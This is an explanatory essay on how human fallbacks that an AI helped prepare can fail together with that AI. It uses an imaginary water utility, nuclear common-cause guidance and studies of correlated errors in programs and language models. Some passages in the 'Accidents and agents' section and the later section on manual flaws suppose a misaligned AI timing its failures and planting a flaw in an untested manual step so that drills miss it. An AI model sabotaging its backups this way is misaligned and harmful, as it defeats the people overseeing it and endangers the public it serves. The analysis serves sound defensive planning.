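# Common-Mode Compromise of Human Fallbacks That Depend on AI

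## What makes a human fallback independent?

Organisations that let an AI system run a service usually plan for people to take over if it fails. The **primary system** is the AI-run system that normally does the work. The **human fallback** is the people, procedures, equipment and authority that take over when the primary system fails or someone has to switch it off. Engineers in older industries, especially nuclear power, have long studied why backups fail at the same time as the systems they back up, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

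An imaginary water utility supplies about 300,000 people through twenty pumping stations, which lift water into hilltop reservoirs. An AI decides which pumps run and how fast, and opens and closes the valves between districts. Shifts of operators once did this from a control room. Now the utility keeps a manual crew of twelve, most of whom have other jobs in the company. If the AI fails, the crew drives to the stations, turns a key on each control panel from "remote" to "local", and starts and stops the pumps by hand, using a printed manual. The reservoirs hold roughly a day's supply, so the crew has some hours before taps run dry. The AI wrote the current edition of the manual, designed the crew's training course, and schedules the drills and pump maintenance.

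### Redundancy, diversity and independence

The utility has redundancy, which in engineering usually means only that a second way of doing the job exists. It also has diversity, since people turning keys work on a different principle from software sending commands. It may still lack **independence**, which means that the primary system's failure does not make the fallback more likely to fail. The probability that the crew fails given that the AI has failed, P(crew fails | AI fails), should be no higher than the crew's overall probability of failure, P(crew fails). Any excess reduces the protection that the fallback offers.

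A fallback's independence is separate from its quality. A crew that fails on half its call-outs, whatever the state of the AI, is independent but bad. An otherwise excellent crew that fails only when the AI is down is more dangerous, because everything the utility records about it on ordinary days looks good.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates the three ideas less sharply in its 2022 glossary of nuclear safety and security terms. Its definition of diversity assumes that the systems are independent and adds that they should differ in ways that reduce the chance of a common failure. They can differ in their working principles, manufacturers or design teams. The last difference is hard for the utility to claim, because the AI that runs the pumps also designed the crew's instructions.

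The IAEA sets two conditions for equipment to be independent. Its ability to work must not be affected by the operation or failure of other equipment, or by the effects of the event that created the need for it. The pump crew could fail both conditions. A faulty AI may still be running, and if it can reopen a valve that the crew has just closed, the crew cannot do its job. A flood that disables the AI's servers may also close the roads to the pumping stations.

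A **common-mode failure** occurs when one cause makes several safeguards fail together. Nuclear engineers usually call this a common-cause failure, and the IAEA keeps "common mode" for cases in which the items also fail in the same way. The wider sense is the useful one for human fallbacks because a control program and a pump crew will seldom fail in the same way. **Common-mode compromise** is the weakening of a fallback, by accident or design, through something it shares with the primary system.

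Such a weakness can go unnoticed for years. The IAEA considers a component failed once it becomes incapable of working, even if no one needs it at the time. People may discover a backup's failure only when they test it or when the main system goes down. A defect that stays hidden until people use the fallback is a **latent fault**.

### How one cause reaches two safeguards

One cause can disable two safeguards only if they share something that exposes both to it. NUREG/CR-5485, a 1998 guide to modelling common-cause failures written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls this shared feature the **coupling factor** and distinguishes it from the root cause. For example, if damp ruins two electric motors in the same basement, damp is the root cause and their shared location is the coupling factor. If one motor were upstairs, the damp would ruin only the other.

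NUREG/CR-5485 sorts coupling factors into three classes: hardware, operation and environment. Hardware factors include a shared design or manufacturer, and environmental ones include a shared location. Operational factors include shared staff, procedures and maintenance schedules. A typical case would be a technician who misreads an instruction and miscalibrates four sensors in one afternoon. Similarly, an AI that runs the pumps and also prepares the crew could compromise both safeguards through a single error. The table applies the three classes to the utility, using invented faults.

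| What the AI does | Coupling factor and class | What the AI and the crew then share | A latent fault that could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the manual | Same procedures (operation) | One picture of the plant, mistakes included | The manual shows a valve as it was before contractors replaced it |
| Trains the crew | Same staff (operation) | One source of knowledge about what can go wrong | The course omits a pump fault that the AI cannot recognise |
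| Schedules maintenance and drills | Same maintenance schedule (operation) | One calendar | The AI's own software update falls in a week when half the crew is away |
| Advises on the budget | No exact match; closest to same staff (operation) | One judgement about which failures deserve money | The stations hold no spare parts for hand-operated valves |
| Supplies the crew's display | Same equipment (hardware) | Sensors and screens | A stuck level sensor misleads the AI and the crew alike |
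| Runs on servers in a pumping station | Same location (environment) | A building and its power supply | One flood stops the AI and the pumps that the crew would run |

The calendar clash is an **uncovered window**, a period when the fallback is unavailable, for instance during maintenance or retraining.

A coupling factor shows where an AI and its human fallback could fail together, but a joint failure also needs a cause that acts through that factor. Suppose the AI puts a wrong telephone number in the crew's manual, and months later a fire destroys the AI's servers. The wrong number hampers the crew, but it would have hampered them just as much on any other day, so it makes the fallback less reliable without making it less independent. Now suppose the AI instead has the wrong capacity on file for a pump. It drives the pump too hard until the motor cuts out, and the manual tells the crew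 to do the same. If the crew follows the manual, the error that made the AI fail will make them fail too, so the fallback is less independent.

Analysts are more likely to underestimate the coupling between a human fallback and the system it backs up than to overestimate it. To model common-cause failures in a reactor, they first pick out groups of components with a high potential to fail together. Members of a group usually share a mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A computer and twelve people look nothing alike, so an analyst searching the utility for similar components might never group them, even though they share a mission and the AI plans the upkeep of both. Analysts can also overestimate coupling. A later NRC report, which takes its definition of these groups from NUREG/CR-5485, warns that modelling uncertainties could in some cases lead to overestimates.

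### An incident with a shared procedure

People who check each other's work can share a coupling factor too. *Human Reliability Analysis for Human-Induced Common-Cause Failures* (Yanada, Nishiono and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs an example from a Japanese nuclear plant. One reactor was down for inspection while its neighbour ran at its rated power. Two workers had to isolate measuring circuits in two sets of the idle reactor's equipment. On the first set, the less experienced worker operated the terminals and the experienced one checked each step against a checklist. On the second set, they swapped roles. At the final step, they moved to the adjacent panel, which belonged to the running reactor, and isolated its circuit instead. The generator tripped, and then the turbine and the reactor.

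The checker was there to catch slips of this kind. But both workers faced the same hard-to-distinguish panels, and both relied on a procedure with no explicit step for confirming which reactor they were about to touch. A second pair of eyes did little good when the page in front of them had the same gap. (It cannot have helped that the checker was by then the novice of the pair, as Yanada and colleagues also point out.)

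Yanada and colleagues then estimated the probability of error twice, once treating the tasks as separate and once linking them through shared influences such as procedures and control panels. The estimate hardly changed, because workers reached each task only by succeeding at the one before, and any failure ended the sequence. In their method, a success counts as evidence that the shared procedure and panels are sound, which lowers the estimated risk for the next task, while a failure raises it. A fallback starts work after a failure, so dependence raises the risk for the pump crew, and the utility can learn very little from the small effect in the Japanese case.

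The incident also fits the distinction reliability analysts draw between conditioning events and trigger events. A **conditioning event** makes a component more likely to fail but doesn't itself cause the failure, while a **trigger event** does. Issuing a procedure without the confirming step was a conditioning event, and it did no harm as long as workers stopped at the right panel. Going to the wrong panel was the trigger event.

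At the utility, the underlying error and the event that triggers the failure might be months apart. In March, contractors replace a valve with one that turns the other way, and nobody updates the records that the AI uses. The AI now has the wrong information about the valve, and it repeats the error in the manual it writes in April. This causes no trouble over the summer because neither the AI nor the crew needs to use that valve. In November, a main bursts and the water has to be rerouted. The AI sends the wrong command, the pressure collapses and safety switches stop the pumps. The crew drives out, follows the manual and turns the same valve the wrong way by hand. If investigators looked only at the burst main, the utility would repair the pipe but leave the error in the manual.

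### Dependence in use and dependence in preparation

Unplugging the AI the moment the main burst in November would have made no difference to the crew, because they had depended on it in preparation and it had finished its part in April. Most people think first of dependence in use, where the crew needs something from the AI during the emergency. If the crew can read reservoir levels only on a screen that the AI feeds, they can't read them if the AI stops. If door locks at the stations check each badge with the AI's servers, the crew may not get in then either.

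Dependence in use is comparatively easy to find. If the utility switches the AI off on a quiet morning, somebody will notice the blank screen within minutes. The fixes are often simple and cheap, such as a mechanical gauge on the reservoir or a metal key in a van.

A human fallback that was prepared with an AI's help still depends on that AI after it is switched off. The crew still has working gauges, a manual and its training, but any errors in the manual or gaps in the training remain. Changing supplier does not help either, because the crew backing up the new AI will still be using the old one's manual. To find this sort of dependence, an auditor has to trace who or what wrote each document, and from which records. The IAEA uses the term "emergency arrangements" for what organisations put in place before a nuclear emergency. These may include authorities and responsibilities, personnel,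 plans, procedures, facilities, equipment and training, and an AI could have contributed to every item.

A paper manual has the advantage that later faults in the AI cannot change it. If a bad software update corrupts the AI this week, a manual that has sat in a locker since April is unaffected, whereas a screen that the AI feeds would pass the corruption on at once. The paper manual still exposes the crew to any mistakes made before it was printed. An online manual that the AI revises every night depends on the AI for its content and also has to be working when the crew needs it.

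### Accidents and agents

All of this could happen without anyone or anything intending it. A **misaligned AI**, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could cause the same faults on purpose. Nuclear security has a similar category, the insider, whom the IAEA describes as an individual with authorised access who could commit or facilitate a harmful act. The IAEA counts such a person as an insider whether or not they have a motive. The same approach suits the utility's AI. A manager can list what it is able to write, teach and schedule without first deciding whether it is misaligned, which nobody at a water company is well placed to judge.

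Intent matters most for timing. Suppose the manual contains a dangerous page for two weeks before somebody corrects it. If the AI's breakdowns are unrelated to that page, one will happen during those two weeks only by bad luck. An agent that wants the two to coincide can wait until the page is in the manual before causing a breakdown, or arrange for the page to be there.

Computer security has worked with this difference for decades. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham (1995) examined the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify users and authenticate transactions. Although these exchanges involve perhaps two to five messages, people kept finding bugs in well-known ones years after they were published, because a hostile opponent can alter the messages at will. Anderson and Needham compared designing for such an opponent to programming a computer whose answers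 are wrong "at the most inconvenient possible moment". In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, the security specialist Schneier (2001) contrasted this with "Murphy's computer", which has to withstand only random errors and mistakes, and which engineers have learned to build for many critical uses.

The utility's plan assumes that the AI will fail by accident, on a day unrelated to the state of the crew. But the AI keeps the crew's calendar and wrote their manual, so if it were misaligned, it would know better than anyone which day to fail.

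## How much protection does a shared cause remove?

A fallback that shares a cause of failure with the AI can still be worth having. How much protection it loses depends on how many of the AI's failures also affect the fallback, and can be calculated with a short formula.

### The joint-failure formula

Let P(A) be the chance that the primary system fails in a given year. Let q be the chance that the fallback, once called, fails for an unrelated reason, such as a van that won't start. The **shared fraction**, c, is the share of primary-system failures whose cause also disables the fallback.

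Now divide the AI's failures into two groups. In a fraction c of them, the cause has already disabled the crew, so the crew is certain to fail. In the remaining 1 − c, the crew has only its own troubles to contend with and fails with probability q. Once the AI has failed, then, the crew's chance of failing is c + (1 − c)q. Multiplying by the chance that the AI fails in the first place gives:

P(both fail) = P(A) × [c + (1 − c)q]

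Suppose a water utility's AI has a 10% chance of failing in any year, and the utility's pump crew fails on 5% of call-outs for reasons unrelated to the AI. Both numbers are invented.

| Shared fraction c | Chance that both fail in a year | Roughly once in | Compared with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 200 years | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.0145 | 69 years | 2.9 times |
| 0.5 | 0.0525 | 19 years | 10.5 times |
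| 1 | 0.1 | 10 years | 20 times |

At c = 1 the crew provides no protection. The second row is more worrying, because a manager could easily dismiss a shared fraction of 0.1. That fraction makes joint failures almost three times as common as they would be with an independent crew, even though the AI's failure leaves the crew unaffected nine times out of ten. The increase is so large because q is small. When a crew rarely fails on its own, even a modest number of failures from shared causes will outnumber its independent ones.

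Better training can't make up for the protection lost to a shared cause. If the utility drilled its crew until q fell to zero, a shared fraction of 0.1 would still leave a joint-failure chance of 0.01 a year, twice that of the ordinary crew with nothing shared. The formula doesn't show whether the AI's help was a mistake, since a manual that raises c may also lower q.

Nuclear engineers have rough figures for a similar quantity. NUREG/CR-5485, the guide that supplied the classes of coupling factor, gives screening values, which analysts use to judge whether common causes could matter in a system before they collect detailed data on it. For a pair of components of which only one has to work, the value is 0.10 if staff test them together and 0.05 if they test them at different times, because staggered tests give a fault in both components less time to stay hidden. Setting c to 0.05 or 0.10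 in the invented case would give a joint-failure chance of 0.00975 or 0.0145, about two or three times the independent figure. The screening values describe components in nuclear plants, not AI systems or pump crews, so the utility can't adopt them as estimates. But they show that engineers with decades of practice in separating equipment still start their analysis with a value above zero.

### Situations that are hard for everyone

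The formula treats a cause as either disabling the crew completely or not affecting it. Some situations are also harder than others, and this alone makes joint failures more common, even between parties that share no staff, documents or suppliers.

The proof comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions side by side, and the majority answer wins. If the versions fail independently, their failure rates multiply, and a few decent programs make one superb system. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, examined what that assumption requires. They imagined a whole population of programmers and asked, for each possible input x, what proportion of them would write a program that gets x wrong. If that proportion is θ(x), two programs picked at random will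 both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In practice some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written independently will tend to fail on the same inputs.

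Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. Neither coin influences the other, so the excess comes entirely from the condition they share.

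The excess can be much larger. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of the water utility's situations are routine, and the AI and the crew each mishandle 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, perhaps two burst mains during a heatwave, and each party mishandles 41% of those. Each party then fails 5% of the time on average. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of situations. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 0.0169, nearly seven times as high.

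The utility calls its crew only after the AI has failed, when the situation is probably a hard one. In this example, hard situations make up 10% of the total but 82% of those in which the AI fails. The crew's chance of failing when called is therefore about 34%, although it fails in only 5% of situations overall. The joint-failure formula gives the same result with a shared fraction of about 0.3.

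Even highly reliable programs can fail together more often than independence predicts, because the excess depends on how unevenly failures are spread across inputs. For one assumed pattern of difficulty, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that it would take seventeen versions of a program, with an average failure rate of two in 10,000 runs, to bring failures of the majority vote below one in a billion. Five would be enough if the versions failed independently.

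Their model assumes that both parties work by the same method and so find the same things hard. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, set out a generalisation by Littlewood and Miller in which each party has its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance, which is positive if the situations that are hard for one party tend to be hard for the other:

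P(both fail) = average failure rate of the first × average failure rate of the second + covariance

The covariance between two parties' failures can also be negative. If they have opposite weaknesses, they fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose the AI fails 9% of the time in half of all situations and 1% of the time in the other half, and the crew has the reverse pattern. Each fails 5% of the time overall, but both fail in only 0.09% of situations, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent.

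This is the best theoretical argument for keeping people as the fallback. An operator standing beside a new valve can see which way it turns, whatever the records contain, while software can balance twenty pumping stations at once, which twelve people with telephones cannot. But a crew that learns its job from the AI's manual may come to struggle with the same cases as the AI. Popov and Littlewood describe a similar trade-off in testing, where some methods, such as running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their answers, make each program more reliable but the pair less diverse. A utility that tests its AI and trains its crew on the same twenty emergencies could expect both to improve on those twenty and remain weak on the emergencies left out.

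### Programs written apart that failed together

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real programs, but Knight and Leveson (1986) supplied some in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities, most with no more than a few years of programming experience, to write the same program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar points, check fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other. To be accepted, each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

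They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

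The programmers worked separately but still made some of the same mistakes. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, about half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and every one of these shared faults appeared at both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with the rest. Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults to the difficulty of the problem and common human misconceptions, not to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

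Some advocates of N-version programming objected to the result, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper made fairly modest claims. It covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson wrote that the method's reliability may be lower than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that the method never works.

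Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, giving the 1986 specification to AI coding agents instead of students. These agents write and test programs on instruction. The study used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the 200 entrance tests. Across a million inputs, at least two of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they failed independently.

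Different companies' tools often produced the same failures. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the overlap came from one geometric mistake that a student could easily have made. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is far too big when the points form a long, flat triangle.

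Ron and colleagues also had the programs vote in threes. Across all 17,296 possible trios, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131, and 68% of the trios never failed. They take this as strong evidence that N-version programming with AI is useful. It is useful, but the averages slightly overstate the benefit because one program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting was very effective at removing the errors that only that program made, but it could not help when two members of a trio had drawn the wrong circle. The worst trios still failed 419 times.

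The utility cannot count on the same gain, because it has only an AI and a crew, with no third party to outvote whichever is wrong. The crew also takes over only after something has gone wrong. The 429 joint failures are more relevant to this kind of fallback.

### Errors that AI vendors share

A program either works or fails, and people can test it a million times. Many of the questions a backup crew would ask an AI depend more on judgement, such as which of two explanations fits the readings or whether a proposed valve sequence looks safe. Several studies from 2026 measured whether models from different companies make different mistakes on questions of judgement and knowledge.

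Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models judge which of two answers to a prompt was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, were right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same items. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, so when one was wrong, another was also wrong roughly six times in ten. By a standard formula for correlated votes, the three together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

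Buying from different companies made almost no difference. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated at 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. A difference in capability did help. When a leading model was paired with a small model with downloadable weights, their errors correlated at only 0.07. The small models were wrong about a third of the time, around three times as often as the leading ones. Even so, a rough calculation from these averages suggests that a small model would repeat no more of a leading model's errors than a leading model from another company would, though it would also disagree with many correct answers.

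The same problem appeared on a legal exam in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models chose the right answer, but a majority vote of all fifteen scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Voting had helped Ron and colleagues' programs, most of which had no faults. It failed here because the models that got hard questions wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer.

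Some pairs of models differ more than others, and they can be identified without relying on the company name. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a file-compression program to measure how much repeated structure two models' texts had in common, then checked how often the same models shared wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of test questions. Among 38 models, shared failure beyond chance averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. A reduction of about half is worthwhile, but even the most different pairs shared failures more often than chance would predict.

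None of these numbers is an estimate of c for a water utility. An error correlation takes exactly the place of c in the joint-failure formula when two parties fail equally often, but the 0.56 correlation comes from choosing between written answers, and pumping water is a different task with different hard cases. The studies do support the weaker claim that changing vendors gives a planner no reason to assume c is near zero.

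### Backup staff with another vendor's AI

Suppose the utility gives its crew tablets with a second company's assistant, to help them run the stations when the main AI is down. This is a sensible precaution against some failures. If a bad update breaks the first company's model, the second should still work, provided the two don't depend on the same network or data centre.

Adding a second vendor does much less to prevent mistakes of understanding. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the covariance formula to AI systems that write, defend and test software, and lists six things that a pair of them can share, including training data, ancestry, tools and the standard they check their work against. A new vendor changes the training procedure and some of the ancestry, but the training data usually overlaps because companies draw on much of the same public material. At the utility,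 the second assistant would probably read the same plant records too. If those records show a valve turning the wrong way, two excellent models from rival companies will give the crew the same wrong instruction, and their agreement will make it more convincing.

A plainer tool might give the crew more protection. Ghanem argues that fixed-rule checks and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover, because they don't share a learned model's blind spots. For the pump crew, that could be a spreadsheet that compares the water entering a reservoir with the water leaving it, and flags a level that doesn't match the difference. It couldn't diagnose a burst main, but its errors would be independent of the AI's as long as its readings came from separate gauges.

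Ghanem points out that a person who reads an AI tool's answer before forming a view is no longer independent of it. A crew member who writes down what seems to be wrong before asking the tablet keeps some chance of noticing when the tablet is mistaken. Ghanem also proposes a way for organisations to measure this dependence using planted errors.

In some ways the crew is a better fallback than another program, though the argument so far has treated it much like one. A program with the wrong circle formula will use it every time, but a person can see that the pressure is dropping, stop turning the valve and telephone someone who remembers the old layout. The reservoirs give the pump crew most of a day to make and undo mistakes, whereas Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing on its first wrong answer. The crew also knows that the AI has just failed, which is a good reason to distrust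 the AI's manual.

People's errors also seem to be more varied than AI models'. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions about public events to three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their forecasting errors. Spiro puts the usual range among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. A crew of twelve who think for themselves might therefore make more varied errors than twelve AI models.

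It is harder to say whether people keep thinking for themselves once they can consult an AI. Spiro looked for signs that AI errors had passed into human forecasts after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, using 179 questions that were open before and after it. The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but growing evidence about the true outcomes could explain the whole shift. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also skilled people who beat all three models, so they had much more reason to trust their own judgement over an AI's than a pump crew that rarely runs the system by hand.

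Keeping AI away from the crew would not guarantee a negative covariance either. Before ChatGPT existed, the human forecasters' errors already varied across subjects in much the same way as the models' errors, although Spiro could compare only five subject areas. Spiro attributes this to the models having learned these biases from human writing. If so, people and AI may share some misconceptions from the start, much as the students of 1986 and the coding agents of 2026 both had trouble with geometry.

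The comparison with separately written programs understates the utility's risk of joint failure, because the utility's crew has spent months learning from the system it is supposed to replace. Knight and Leveson kept their programmers apart, and the programs still failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent.

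## What changes when AI writes the contingency procedures?

The water utility is imaginary, but its AI-written manual is plausible. Emergency planners already use AI for parts of this work, and nuclear engineers are trying it on safety documents.

### Where AI already drafts plans

Aspen Digital's *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (2026) draws on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 American government, nonprofit, intergovernmental and academic organisations. The AI tools they mentioned most often were large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Participants used these models to research and summarise information, prepare plans for particular incidents and invent exercise scenarios. One official, the only emergency manager in his jurisdiction, used them at night to research the plans he worked on during the day. Some participants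 had an employer-approved model, while others, or their staff, used personal accounts. The Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), a companion report, treats this informal use as a sign of both risk and unmet demand.

It is harder to say how common the practice is. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of state emergency offices had some access to AI, but only 23% of local ones did. It also counts 1,179 AI products that could support emergency work. Only 12% of these were for preparedness, so a planner who wants help with a plan will probably turn to a general-purpose chatbot.

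The evidence for utilities and hospitals is thinner. Jensen and colleagues judge that utilities and public health agencies are further along with AI than emergency offices, but mainly in administration and communication. Those uses are quite different from writing a manual for running pumps by hand. Some employers have presumably gone further, since Mitchell (2026) warns in *When AI Becomes Exhibit A* that workplace emergency plans created or influenced by AI could expose employers to legal claims after an injury.

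Most of the visible AI work in the nuclear industry concerns documents for regulators. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu et al., 2026) examined the use of generative AI to produce safety-basis documents, which set out a facility's hazards and the controls on them. A month later, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026) announced a demonstration of AI tools for licensing, run with two national laboratories, Microsoft and Everstar. Licensing reports for American test reactors include sections on procedures and emergency planning, though the reports are not operating manuals. eWeek reported in 2025 that the operator of the Diablo Canyon plant in California was introducing an AI tool to search its records and procedures, a job that took staff about 15,000 hours a year. A vice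 president of the company described the tool as a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker".

Organisations are still working out how to review what these tools produce. One jurisdiction in Aspen Digital's workshops had a language model assess its plans against set criteria, then asked an experienced planner to validate the result, an approach it called "trust but verify". Managers elsewhere feared that their staff, especially the less experienced, would not catch the models' errors. In April 2026, the Energy Department's next steps still included a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies in AI-drafted licensing documents, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026).

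### Four flaws and three ways to look for them

The utility could check its new manual in three ways. In a read-through, an engineer reviews the text. In a tabletop exercise, the crew talks through an imaginary emergency. In a live exercise, the crew drives to the stations and carries out the steps.

| Flaw in the manual | Would a read-through find it? | Would a tabletop exercise? | Would a live exercise? |
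|---|---|---|---|
| It has no page on losing the AI | Only if the reviewer asks what is missing | Yes, if the scenario is the loss of the AI | Yes, if staff switch the AI off |
| A step needs a tool that will be down | Only if the reviewer traces what each tool runs on | Seldom | Yes, if everything that depends on the AI is off too |
| A wrong but plausible value appears at every station | Only by comparison with an outside source | Almost never | Yes, if the crew pushes the equipment far enough |
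| Someone or something put the flaw there on purpose | Only a clumsy one | Seldom | Only if the crew happens to try that step |

A manual can have good chapters on burst mains, power cuts and contaminated water but nothing on losing the AI. This is an easy omission if the AI wrote the manual from old plans that predate its use. Reviewers tend to judge what is on the page, so they may not notice the gap, though anyone who looks for it will find it in minutes. In exercises, the choice of scenario matters more than realism. A crew could rehearse burst mains for years without discovering that nobody has written down who may switch the AI off. If the AI also writes the drill scenarios, it may leave its own loss out of those too.

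The manual may also omit the case where the AI is still running but producing wrong outputs. Risk and Resilience Hub's *What Your BIA Misses When AI Is in the Critical Path* (2026), an article by a business continuity adviser, argues that manual procedures usually assume the failed system's earlier outputs are correct. If an AI has been making mistakes for days before anyone notices, the people who take over will start from those mistakes. The pump crew might leave a station until last because the AI's log wrongly shows its reservoir as full. The article offers opinion and no data, but it fairly criticises exercises for typically simulating a system that has stopped, since a crew that has practised only for outages has not practised deciding which of the AI's recent records to discard.

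Steps that rely on unavailable tools are harder to spot because they look ordinary. Suppose the manual tells the crew to check the pressure on the control-room dashboard before opening a valve. That is good practice, but the dashboard gets its data from the AI. Commercial AI products for emergency work often have similar dependencies. Jensen and colleagues found that 78% of them stop working without a continuous internet connection and only 10% work fully offline. About one in five is an add-on that needs another product to function, so a tool can fail because of a product that its name doesn't mention.

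A tabletop exercise won't reveal the problem, because participants only have to say "we check the pressure", not do it. A live exercise won't reveal it either if the dashboard is still working. The crew needs a **disconnection drill**, in which they switch off the AI and everything that depends on it and do the work themselves.

Nuclear plants had trouble with wrong values long before generative AI. NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC guide to common-cause failures, includes a case in which one procedural error left two auxiliary feedwater pumps wrongly set. These pumps are a fallback that supplies water to a reactor's steam generators when the normal supply is lost. At the utility, one wrong pressure limit in the AI's template would reach twenty stations.

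A reviewer has little chance of catching such a number by reading, since a limit of six bar looks as reasonable as one of four. Comparing the stations' manuals would give false reassurance, because all twenty would agree. The reviewer has to check the number against the manufacturer's data sheet or the plate on the pump. A live exercise could expose the error, but only if the crew runs the pump up to the limit, and many drills stop once the motor has started. However, a proper test at one station can reveal a mistake at all the others that have the same equipment.

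A misaligned AI could introduce any of these flaws deliberately, though this is the most speculative of the four cases. A planted flaw could look the same as an accidental one, especially if the AI chose a rarely used page and an error with an innocent explanation. As an invented example, suppose the AI has sabotaged one of the manual's 200 steps and a live exercise tries 20 of them. If a person picks the 20 at random, the exercise has a 10% chance of including the bad step. Ten exercises, each with a new random selection, would raise the chance to about 65%. If the AI knows beforehand which steps the crew will try, it can sabotage one that they won't, which reduces the chance to zero. Even if an exercise exposed the flaw, the utility would probably take it for a slip, correct the page and trust the rest of the AI's work as before.

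### Two checks with the same definitions

Engineers often guard against wrong values by calculating them twice. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes how such a check failed in a project comparing two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. Each catalogue lists about 70,000 objects, too many to trace by hand, so the software computed each of seven counts by two routes. One worked directly from the catalogue files, and the other queried a database of more than two million linked facts that the software had built from those files. The run would have failed if the two routes had disagreed on any count. They agreed on all seven, but three of the counts were wrong.

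The worst error concerned objects that one catalogue listed as gone and the other as still in orbit. Both routes counted 932 of these, when the figure should have been about 220. The two routes used different languages and data structures, but they had imported the same constants, including a list of status codes that meant "gone". Both took every code missing from that list to mean "still in orbit". In fact, many of the missing codes mark a transition, such as docking. For the Gemini 8 spacecraft, one catalogue's record ended when it docked with another vehicle, while the other catalogue recorded its landing. Both catalogues were right, and both routes counted a contradiction. (The other two wrong counts had separate causes. One came from a catalogue file that nobody had downloaded.)

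Rovai found the mistake by going over the data again, because the results "felt thin", and this time reading the catalogue's definitions of its codes. No alarm had flagged it. The count fell to 261, which was still wrong, because the correction treated every explosion or collision as the end of an object, although the wreckage often stays in orbit under the same catalogue number. The objects' later histories, in a file the software had never read, settled the count at 220. By then Rovai had built three new checks to prevent a repeat of the first error, but none had flagged the second.

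Rovai describes one incident and does not estimate how often such checks fail. The same mechanism would easily apply at the utility, though, because a second program would probably read the same plant records as the first. The utility's equivalent of the catalogue's definitions and histories is the equipment itself, which somebody has to inspect in person.

### Reading the draft first

Rovai also tried asking AI for a better check, giving three of Anthropic's Claude models the faulty code and requesting a second way to compute the count. Some requests asked for an independent method, some forbade sharing code with the original, and some included the catalogue's definitions. Of the 75 resulting programs, 72 gave the same wrong answer of 932, including 29 of the 30 written with the definitions. One program's comments correctly explained that an exploded object continues as debris, but the program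 still classified it as the faulty code had. Only one of the 75 would have exposed the mistake, because it stopped to list the codes it had no rule for.

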